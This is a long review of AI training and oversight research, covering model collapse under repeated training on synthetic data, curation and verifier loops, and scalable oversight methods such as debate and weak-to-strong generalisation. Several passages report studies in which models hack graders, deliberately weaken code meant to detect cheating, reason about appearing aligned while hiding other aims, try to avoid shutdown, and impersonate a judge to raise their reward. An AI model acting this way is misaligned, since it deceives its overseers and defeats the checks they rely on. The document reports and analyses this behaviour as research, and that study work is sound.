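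Multi-teacher distillation often meets this condition, because the specialists and the student start from the same model. The number experiments show that inspecting the data is a poor safeguard. A person reading the lists would have found nothing wrong, and the researchers' attempts to detect the trait with other models also failed. The experiments don't show that a bad trait would survive training with several teachers. Testing the teacher and the finished student can reveal a trait, but only if the tests cover it. Starting the teacher from a different model than the student should prevent traits from passing this way, but it would mean giving up a convenient recipe.

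### When exploiting a grader changes other behaviour

The damage from a bad grader has so far mostly stayed within the task it graded, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that it can spread. They used either synthetic documents or a prompt to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as exiting the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable.

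The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its scores worsened on every test of misaligned behaviour. Nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it deliberately weakened the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims.

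The researchers made cheating more likely than usual by supplying the tricks and choosing vulnerable environments. Their experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect using a different method. After being fine-tuned on examples of gaming a grader in mostly harmless tasks, GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by trying to avoid being shut down.

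Ordinary human feedback only partly fixed the misalignment. After RLHF on chat-style prompts, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in many agent tasks, so an audit that sampled only conversations would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did penalising the cheating so that the model never learned it. A person reading a few dozen transcripts, or an automated monitor, could supply that penalty for a trick as blatant as leaving the test program early.

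One odd remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This "inoculation prompting" cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to act against its developer's wishes. Unlike penalties, this method doesn't require a person or monitor to recognise each exploit, but it doesn't stop the cheating or fix the faulty grader.

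## Does repeated training on model output need a minimum share of human data?

A model can pass on a fault it learned from a bad grader if its answers become training data for the next model. In self-consuming training, each generation of a model learns partly from the outputs of earlier ones. This process can lose information even if every grader is sound.

Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample may leave it out. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences a model writes is in Welsh, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences from the first. The chance that none of them is in Welsh is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no Welsh to learn from, and later models can't recover it from each other's output. Content that appears in one sentence out of ten has practically no chance of disappearing this way.

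Variation shrinks for a similar reason. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues prove this for a bell curve in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). If a researcher fits a curve to some data, draws samples from the curve, fits a new curve to those samples and repeats, the expected spread shrinks towards zero. For a single variable, it halves about every 25 generations with 10 samples per generation and about every 275 with 100, so larger samples slow the loss but don't prevent it.

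*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects and that the rare parts of the original data disappear. It is the best-known demonstration of this effect, which researchers call model collapse.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discarded the old data at every generation, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model on it.

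When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction errors on test stories rose with each generation. By the tenth, one model wrote "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." Errors stayed level or fell, regardless of model size, when the new stories were added to the old ones instead. The larger training set doesn't explain this, because models trained on purely synthetic collections that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement. Adding new data to old worked less well for a model that generated human faces, which still deteriorated slowly and stopped producing details such as glasses.

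For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the difference can be calculated exactly. Let *c* be the expected squared error of the first generation. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after *n* generations is *nc*, a linear growth that *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already established. If the data accumulate, it is

$$E_n = c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,c$$

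The data added at generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set, so their random noise is scaled by 1/*i* and its square by 1/*i*². After 100 generations, the error is 100*c* if new data replace the old and 1.63*c* if they accumulate. If the training set is purely synthetic but grows at the same rate, the error is about 5.2*c* and still rising.

By then the original data make up 1% of the accumulated training set, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The theorem therefore requires no minimum share, only that the original data stay in the set.

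The original data don't have to come from people either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiments were also model output. These data prevented collapse because they were a fixed set of examples that later models' errors couldn't change.

### Random errors and bias

Accumulation limits the damage so well because random errors partly cancel. A bias that points the same way in every generation doesn't cancel. Suppose 5% of human-written answers open with a compliment to the user, and each round of training makes the model do this half a percentage point more often than its training data do. Let *d* be the bias that each generation adds, *b* the total bias so far, and *a* the share of human data in each training set. Then

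$$b_{t+1} = (1-a)\,b_t + d$$

and the bias stops growing when it reaches *d*/*a*. With 10% human data it settles at 10*d*, or 5 points, so 10% of the model's answers open with a compliment. With 1% human data it settles at 100*d*, or 50 points, and 55% of them do. Without human data, it grows until every answer opens that way. The human share determines how far the model drifts, and there is no threshold above zero at which the drift suddenly becomes unlimited.

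| Training data for each generation | Bias after 10 generations | After 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 10*d* | 100*d* | No limit |
| 1% human data | 9.6*d* | 63*d* | 100*d* |
| 10% human data | 6.5*d* | 10*d* | 10*d* |
| All earlier data kept, starting from human data | 2.9*d* | 5.2*d* | No limit, but very slow growth |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise claims, in its analysis of Gaussian models, that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. But an experiment would have to run for many generations to detect the difference, because after ten, the bias with 1% real data is almost the same as with none.

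The last row comes from putting a constant bias into Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula for the fitted model, which gives *d*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*). This sum has no upper limit, so their bound on the error holds for random noise but not for bias. The sum grows slowly, though, reaching about 10*d* after 10,000 generations. At generation 100, human data make up 1% of the accumulated set, the same share as in the second row, but the bias is about a twelfth as large because much of the accumulated synthetic data comes from early models that had barely drifted. Knowing that a developer used 1% human data is therefore not enough to predict the drift.

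A threshold does appear if models exaggerate the biases in their training data. Suppose each unit of bias in the synthetic data becomes *g* units in the next model:

$$b_{t+1} = g(1-a)\,b_t + d$$

The bias now settles only if *g*(1 − *a*) is below 1, that is, if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. If each model exaggerates the bias by a quarter (*g* = 1.25), more than 20% of the data must be human, and below that share the bias grows with each new model.

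Bertrand and colleagues prove a result with a threshold of this type. It covers generators that learn by making their training data more probable, including common image generators, when each generation fine-tunes the previous one on real examples and its own output. The loop is stable near the best achievable model if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real examples, ε is the distance between the best achievable model and the real data, and *L* and α describe how the training objective curves near that model. Even if ε is zero, λ must be below one half, so more than two-thirds of the data must be real. The first model must also start close enough to the best one.

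The theorem's condition, more than two-thirds real data, guarantees stability but isn't necessary for it. In a test on photographs of faces, retraining on half real and half synthetic images gave about the same quality as retraining on real images alone, so the condition seems to have been stricter than this model needed.

### When people choose what the next model learns

People can steer a self-consuming loop without writing any of the data, by choosing which outputs go into the next training set. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this in 2024 for curators who share the same preferences. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the analysis to curators who disagree. In each round, the model produces *K* candidates, a person picks one, and the next model is trained to imitate the picks. Better-liked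 candidates are more likely to be picked, and with two candidates the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry rule behind InstructGPT's reward model.

When *K* is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by its appeal divided by the average appeal. Suppose a model gives formal and chatty answers equally often, and people find the chatty ones 10% more appealing. The odds of a chatty answer then rise by a factor of 1.1 per round, so 72% of answers are chatty after 10 rounds and 99% after 50. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average appeal keeps rising towards its maximum. The loop therefore optimises the curators' preferences without anyone training a reward model.

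It also removes everything else. Only average appeal matters in this large-*K* case, so an answer that a minority strongly prefers can disappear. A small error in measuring preferences could also reverse the result. If formal answers were 1% more appealing instead, they would eventually take over completely.

Mixing reference data into every round can make the outcome stable. Zhao and colleagues prove that it does if the reference share is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 50% for two candidates and 90% for ten. This matches the threshold 1 − 1/*g* with *g* = *K*, because their proof allows that choosing among *K* candidates could magnify a difference *K*-fold. It is an open question whether a smaller share would also make the outcome stable.

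These percentages are probably high because the proof is difficult, and they don't measure how much human data a developer needs. As *K* grows, the guarantee requires a reference share approaching 100%. But when Zhao and colleagues use a different method to analyse an unlimited number of candidates directly, any share above zero can be enough, provided the reference data already contain some of the most appealing outputs.

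In the example with formal and chatty answers, suppose the reference data contain equal numbers of each. With many candidates per round, chatty answers eventually make up 95% of the total if reference data are 1% of the training data, 68% if they are 10%, and 52% if they are half. As with the compliments, a larger share of reference data means less drift. Zhao and colleagues also allow the reference data to come from the original model, so a loop can be stable without new human data, but it would then be anchored to that model's output, including its errors.

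### When the curators change too

In these analyses, people's preferences stay the same while the model changes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead assume that users gradually come to like what the model shows them. They cite evidence that this happens, including a finding that people who write with a biased AI assistant shift their opinions on the subject they are writing about.

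Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with users simulated by a formula. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and all the training data were synthetic, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. The simulated users' preferences changed only slowly in this test, so the model mainly amplified their initial preferences. They also prove that if one kind of output starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences, the model ends up producing only that kind and users' preferences settle on it too.

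When ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures made up 90% of each training set, the ten categories stayed close to equal from either starting point. At the experiment's settings, though, the theorem that guarantees a single outcome would apply only if no more than about one image in ten billion were synthetic. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is conservative.

They also found that the choice of reference data can matter as much as the quantity. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the images. An evenly balanced reference set failed to achieve this when it made up 50% of the training data but succeeded at 80%. A set chosen to favour those four categories succeeded with only 33% of the training data, and collecting it cost about a third less than the balanced set at 80%, on the researchers' own price scale. Choosing data this way requires the developer to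 know in advance which categories it wants to protect, and any category left off the list could still disappear.

### When several models feed one another

Models also learn from other developers' models, as Tülu 3 did from GPT-4o. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, with people choosing some of the synthetic data. It proves that both models settle if the share of real data in each one's training data is above some threshold below 100%. The proof assumes that each training loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks in general.

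More surprisingly, they find that adding human-curated data can make a model worse by its own users' standards. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, curators of a captioning model prefer captions that are accurate and short. In each round, their choices directly raise accuracy by 1 unit and reduce detail by 1 unit. An image generator learns from the captions, and the captioning model learns from the generator's images, so 80% of any lost detail carries over into the next round. Each missing unit of detail also lowers accuracy by 0.3 units. The loss of detail settles at 5 units, since 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. Accuracy therefore ends up 0.5 units lower than it would have been without curation, since 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5.

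Zhang and colleagues give a text-and-image example that also produces −0.5. With their numbers, though, repeated retraining would move the models away from that point, so the example shows only that such a point can exist.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained two image generators, one with simulated curators who liked warm colours and the other with simulated curators who liked cool ones. They then raised the curated share of the first model's data from 50% to 60%. This improved the model when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but made it worse in a setting where more did. In that setting, some of the added images had been chosen for cool colours, which the first model's users disliked. The change also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so curation was not the only difference. A developer that buys or collects curated data from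 elsewhere would need to know whose preferences it reflects.

### Filtering by a verifier

A developer can also bring outside information into the loop by keeping only the outputs that pass a check. Feng and colleagues argue for this in a 2025 paper, *Beyond model collapse: Scaling up with synthesized data requires verification*.

If a verifier accepts each output with a fixed probability, each round of filtering multiplies that output's share by its acceptance rate divided by the average rate, just as human choice does with a very large number of candidates. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, repeated filtering therefore leaves the model producing only the outputs with the highest acceptance rate, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model.

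Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% contain mistakes that the verifier always catches, and 2% contain a mistake that it never catches. If the verifier accepts every right answer, then after one round of filtering and retraining, 97% of the answers are right and 3% contain the mistake it misses. The model has improved a great deal without any human-written answers, but it will keep making that mistake at the same rate in every further round.

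A small bias in the verifier makes the outcome much worse. If the verifier accepts every answer with the hidden mistake but only 95% of right answers, the odds of that mistake rise by about 5% per round. After 66 rounds, half the answers contain it, and eventually nearly all do. The loop converges on the verifier's error instead of collapsing, and the acceptance rate approaches 100%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on self-improving systems in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness fell.

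A verifier also doesn't preserve variety, however accurate it is. A proof checker accepts both common and unusual proofs, so an unusual one can still disappear by chance, like the Welsh sentences. Keeping old outputs in the training set would address this problem.

### From copying to reinforcement learning

The theorems about shares of real data apply to models that imitate a training set. In reinforcement learning, the grader can supply outside information even if people wrote none of the responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got such information from reference answers and tests, so a minimum percentage of human-written examples would have no clear meaning for that run. The results for verifiers apply more directly, since reinforcement learning also makes accepted outputs more common.

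A penalty for drifting from a starting model, which InstructGPT's recipe included, plays a similar role to reference data. If training fully optimises a fixed reward *r* with penalty strength β, each response's probability becomes proportional to its starting probability times e^(*r*/β), so the penalty limits the total drift. But if the developer resets the starting point to the newest model after each round, the factor after *T* rounds is e^(*Tr*/β). Ten rounds then move the model as far as one round with a tenth of the penalty. Developers that repeatedly turn students into new teachers, as Xiaomi proposes, may face the same problem unless they tie later rounds to something fixed.

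Collecting fresh human labels in every round may not prevent repeated training from reinforcing errors. In iterative RLHF, developers collect new labels on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model on them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can produce a feedback loop. The language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and because the reward model is then retrained on those responses, its errors can be reinforced. The paper compares the result to model collapse, but attributes it to exploitation of the reward model rather than to errors that accumulate by chance.

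In the simplest version of the analysis, the reward model learns from correct ratings each time, so a shortage of accurate labels doesn't cause the failure. The small-scale tests suggest that the failure is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. It can then fit the responses it was just trained on but inaccurately score those the language model shifts to next.

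Gauthier and colleagues propose making the language model account for how its responses will change the reward model. A response that scores too high now may score lower once its label has corrected the reward model, and ordinary training ignores this. They add a penalty that approximates this effect. The penalty prevented the collapse in simple simulations and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but it has not yet been shown to do so at the scale of models developers release.

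## How much human judgement do alignment techniques assume?

A reward model can go wrong even when people rate every response correctly. On hard tasks, people may be unable to rate responses correctly, or may take far too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal contracts as an example. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions, so a label of "correct" means little unless an expert has read every passage.

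A lawyer reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word contract. A developer that wanted lawyers to compare 10,000 pairs of such contracts would need about 133,000 hours of reading, or some 70 years of full-time work. Learning from human feedback also assumes that a lawyer who has read both contracts can tell which is better.

AI feedback based on written principles removes most of this reading, because a judge model applies the principles and they don't get longer when the contract does. But people still have to check the judge. By the earlier formula, measuring one model's acceptance rate to within three points could take about 437 human labels, or roughly 2,900 hours at nearly seven hours each. Between checks, the developer assumes that the judge applies the principles as people would, even to answers that training has shaped to score well with it.

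Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise models whose work they can't fully check themselves. These methods use AI to get more supervision from each human judgement, and each method assumes something about what the AI can do.

### Helpers for the evaluator

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. The developer first trains models on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those models then help people judge a harder task, and the developer uses the resulting labels to train a reward model for it. For the contract, one helper might list each party's obligations, another might look for inconsistently defined terms, and a third might find relevant court rulings. The lawyer reads their reports instead of all 100,000 words.

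Each helper needs its own human feedback, and if its reports are hard to judge, it needs helpers too. With three helpers per task and two levels of helpers, the developer trains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 reward models. At 10,000 comparisons each, that is 130,000 comparisons, though most would concern short reports. Sharing helpers between tasks reduces the total. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of levels.

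The method assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it, and that the judging can be split into parts that are easier still. Some tasks may not split this way. For example, a contract can be unfair as a whole even if each clause is fair on its own. Errors also accumulate. If a lawyer judging the contract relies on three reports, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 86%.

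### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in the same year. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, while another, the critic, argues against it. They take turns, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards whatever persuades the judge. The hope is that the honest side wins, because a false answer has a flaw somewhere and the critic only has to show it to the judge.

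*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains debate's theoretical appeal using a logical formula. If a model claims that some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, it can show that combination, and the judge can check it quickly. Most hard questions have no such short proof. With a critic, though, the judge can also check claims like "whatever objection you raise, there is an answer to it". If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

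Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a false argument can be hard to refute even for a model that knows it is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses the example of a proposer who claims that a very large number is prime, splits the possible divisors into ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. The critic can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the statements about the ranges must be false. But finding the false one amounts to factoring the number, which may be beyond both debaters.

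### Reading one sentence of a long contract

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater never needs much more computation than solving the problem would take. Their theorem concerns a procedure of *T* steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. If *l* is the length of one such question, then:

| | Work required |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater's computation | proportional to *T* log *T* |
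| The judge's computation | proportional to *l* log *T* |
| Questions to human judgement | a constant, whatever *T* is |

They call it "doubly-efficient" because both the debaters' work and the judge's work stay manageable.

A law firm's written procedure for reviewing a contract might say to check each sentence against the contract's definitions, the client's instructions and the law, and then to look for missing clauses. The proposer drafts a contract of 2,000 sentences, carries out every step of the procedure and records what it predicts a lawyer would conclude at each. The critic either accepts the record or challenges one entry. For example, it might challenge the entry for sentence 1,204, where the proposer recorded that the limit on liability fits the contract's definition of "losses". A lawyer then reads that sentence and the definition. The critic wins if she disagrees with the entry,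 and otherwise the proposer wins.

Nobody reads the rest of the contract, and the lawyer can rely on it only because the critic would have won by naming any false entry. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing one another's answers. This makes it harder for the proposer to adjust its story as the debate goes on. If the contract grows to 20,000 sentences, the debaters do somewhat more than ten times as much work, but the lawyer still answers one question.

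The theorem covers only procedures that people would trust if they carried out every step themselves. If the firm's procedure doesn't include a search for missing clauses, the debate won't reveal that the contract lacks a termination clause. Both debaters must also predict accurately what a lawyer would say at each of thousands of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

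The "constant" number of human judgements, which doesn't grow with the length of the task, can also be enormous. People often disagree, so another version of the theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. In one example, a model acting as the proposer reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. How close depends on a number *K*, which measures how strongly small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires the prediction to be within about a sixth of a percentage point of the raters' average. Measuring an average that precisely takes about 20 million judgements, and the number grows with the square of *K*.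 The proof wasn't designed to keep the constants small, so practical debates might need far fewer judgements.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debate itself can be any length.

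If the answer could depend on any of the *n* bits in the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so with ℓ bits, all the judge's possible paths together reach fewer than 2^ℓ places, and those places must include all *n* bits of the question. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is 20 bits. A judge who chooses at random where to look can save at most about three bits.

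The upper limit comes from a debate much like the one about the contract. Any fixed yes-or-no computation can be written as a circuit of *s* simple gates, each combining two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic writes the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs:

$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

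For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge needs to read 33 bits, 30 of which only specify where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* for an *n*-bit question are essentially those in PSPACE, the same class that perfect debaters could already settle. They say this means "around 20 queries" in practice for a million-bit question. But 20 is the minimum, and the number the theorem guarantees to be enough depends on the size of the circuit.

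This result is consistent with the earlier one, in which the number of questions stayed constant, because the 2023 theorem counts only questions put to human judgement, while the 2026 bounds also count the bits the judge reads to find the disputed step. Neither measures minutes of work. Although reading one bit from a circuit takes no judgement, a lawyer could need an hour to answer one question about a liability clause.

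### When the critic can't find the flaw

The 2026 bounds assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when the critic can't tell which part of an argument is false. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it. The proposer says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who knows nothing about the papers and picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these errors.

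Whether a paper is sound may itself depend on 99 smaller claims, each of which may depend on 99 more, and so on. With five levels, the critic has to pick a false entry five times in a row, which happens about once in 1,024 debates. A 95% chance of catching the lie takes roughly 3,000 debates, each ending in one human judgement. That is a lot for one question, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion judgements needed to check every claim at the bottom level. Li and colleagues prove that no other method can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. This limit applies to the total number of questions asked by the judge and the honest critic. The doubly-efficient protocol can use a single human judgement here, but only if the debaters work through all 9.5 billion claims.

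If the proposer said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, one false entry would overturn the claim, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, the proposer loses for relying on such a fragile argument, so some true but closely balanced claims may be impossible to defend.

The contract is even more fragile, since one bad sentence can ruin it. If only one sentence is bad, a critic that picks sentences at random would find it only once in 2,000 debates, so the lawyer's one question is enough only if the critic is good at finding bad sentences.

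### From a verdict to a trained model

These results apply to one question at a time and assume the debaters already know how to argue, but a developer has to train them first. If training takes 100,000 debates and a person settles one disputed step in each, people make 100,000 judgements. None of the theorems covers how many debates training takes.

Lechner and colleagues study the neglected case in which debaters don't know at the start how the judge decides. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but not the true answer. The study measures success by how few wrong answers the proposer gives over the whole sequence of debates. It finds cases in which debaters who argue against each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make only a fixed number of mistakes. Competitive debate may therefore work well for checking answers but poorly for teaching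 a model to find them.

Lechner and colleagues' result on judges' errors is more worrying. In ordinary learning from labels, if *k* labels are wrong, a good algorithm makes about *k* mistakes plus a smaller amount. For debate, they construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some constant multiple of *d* × *k* when *k* verdicts are wrong. If *d* is 10 and the judge is right 99% of the time, the model could still be wrong on something like 10% of questions however long it trains. These are worst cases, and errors may be much less frequent on practical problems.

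### Debates with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. In a comparison group, where a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

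The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% could still be no better than guessing, since the percentages imply 92 judges and therefore a margin of error of about ten points. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another didn't help.

Model judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though that drop could be due to chance.

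Judges can also be swayed by a debater's style and framing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can mislead without lying, because the way it frames true evidence affects how a judge interprets it.

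These experiments used debate to help a judge but did not train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge simply graded solutions, the model learned to exploit it. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near the peak.

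However, debate needed a word limit to work. Without one, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words and concluded that without some such restriction, debate training probably teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default. They also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but it learned only slowly, which is some evidence against the idea that truth is easier to defend.

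No person judged any of these debates, so the experiment shows that debate can make a weak AI judge more effective, but not how many fewer human judgements it requires. The experiment also needed an answer key to confirm that debate had worked, and the tasks for which developers most want debate don't have one. Model judges may help only in some conditions. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

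### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalisation, people don't try to make their labels better. They give a strong model labels that contain mistakes and hope that it learns what they meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Since no model was clearly better than people across the board, they used a weak model in place of people and fine-tuned a strong one on its labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

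$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

For example, a supervisor might be right 60% of the time, and a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels 75% of the time. If training on correct labels would have brought the strong model to 80%, it has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 75%. A score of 0% means the strong model only matched its supervisor.

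Strong models trained on weaker models' labels consistently did better than their supervisors. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, simple fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. This was the weakest result, and it matters most for replacing human labels because predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to what a reward model does.

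Burns and colleagues also warned that a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for people. A strong model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a weak model.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on where the gap starts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model reached 72.6% accuracy with a judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. They report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last. But the judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems. If the gap starts at that figure, as in the 2023 formula, the model recovered 56% of it without debate and 76% with debate. The comparison is loose, because the judge graded solutions instead of supplying answers. Still, it shows that even with ordinary AI feedback, the model outperformed its supervisor by 5.9 points before it learned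 to cheat.

Much of the newer work tries to explain the effect. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats it as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) emphasises what the model learned before fine-tuning. If they are right, weak labels should work well for concepts that are common in human text and poorly for new ones. But pretrained knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that the effect can occur even in simple networks whose internal features are random. A larger network can smooth out some of a smaller one's errors without already knowing the right answer. This smoothing would do little to correct a mistake that people make consistently.

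| Technique | What people supply | How it grows with difficulty | Assumption that carries the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Comparisons of whole answers | Time per label grows with the length of the answer | People can tell which answer is better |
| Written principles with AI feedback | Principles, and labels to check the judge | The principles hardly grow; each checking label takes longer | The judge applies the principles as people would, even after training has adapted to it |
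| Recursive reward modelling | Labels for the task and for every helper | With the number of helpers, at worst exponentially with the number of levels | Judging splits into parts that are easier than the task |
| Debate | A procedure people would trust, and verdicts on disputed steps | Constant or logarithmic per question if the critic can find the flaw; otherwise up to exponential with depth | An honest debater can win, and the judge is right about small steps |
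| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Labels that may be wrong | The number need not grow, but the share of errors does | The strong model learns what people meant and not their mistakes |

### Does pretraining already supply the values?

In several of these techniques, the model's knowledge of what people would say replaces some human labels. In debate theory, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explicitly assume that the debaters can predict human judgements from pretraining and self-play, so only the judge's questions go to real people.

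Some researchers argue that pretraining on human text supplies most of the values a model needs. People have written at length about what is kind, fair or dangerous, and a model can't predict their writing well without learning something about these judgements. A few labels would then be enough to select the behaviour people want from what the model already knows. John Wentworth set out a version of this idea in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, though he thought it was unlikely to work.

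A small number of labels might be enough if pretraining has already narrowed the possibilities. Suppose it has narrowed them to a million ways of behaving. If each comparison rules out half of those that remain, 20 comparisons single out one. If the labels are right only 80% of the time, it would take at least 72 comparisons. Teaching the same behaviour to a model that knew nothing about people would take far more.

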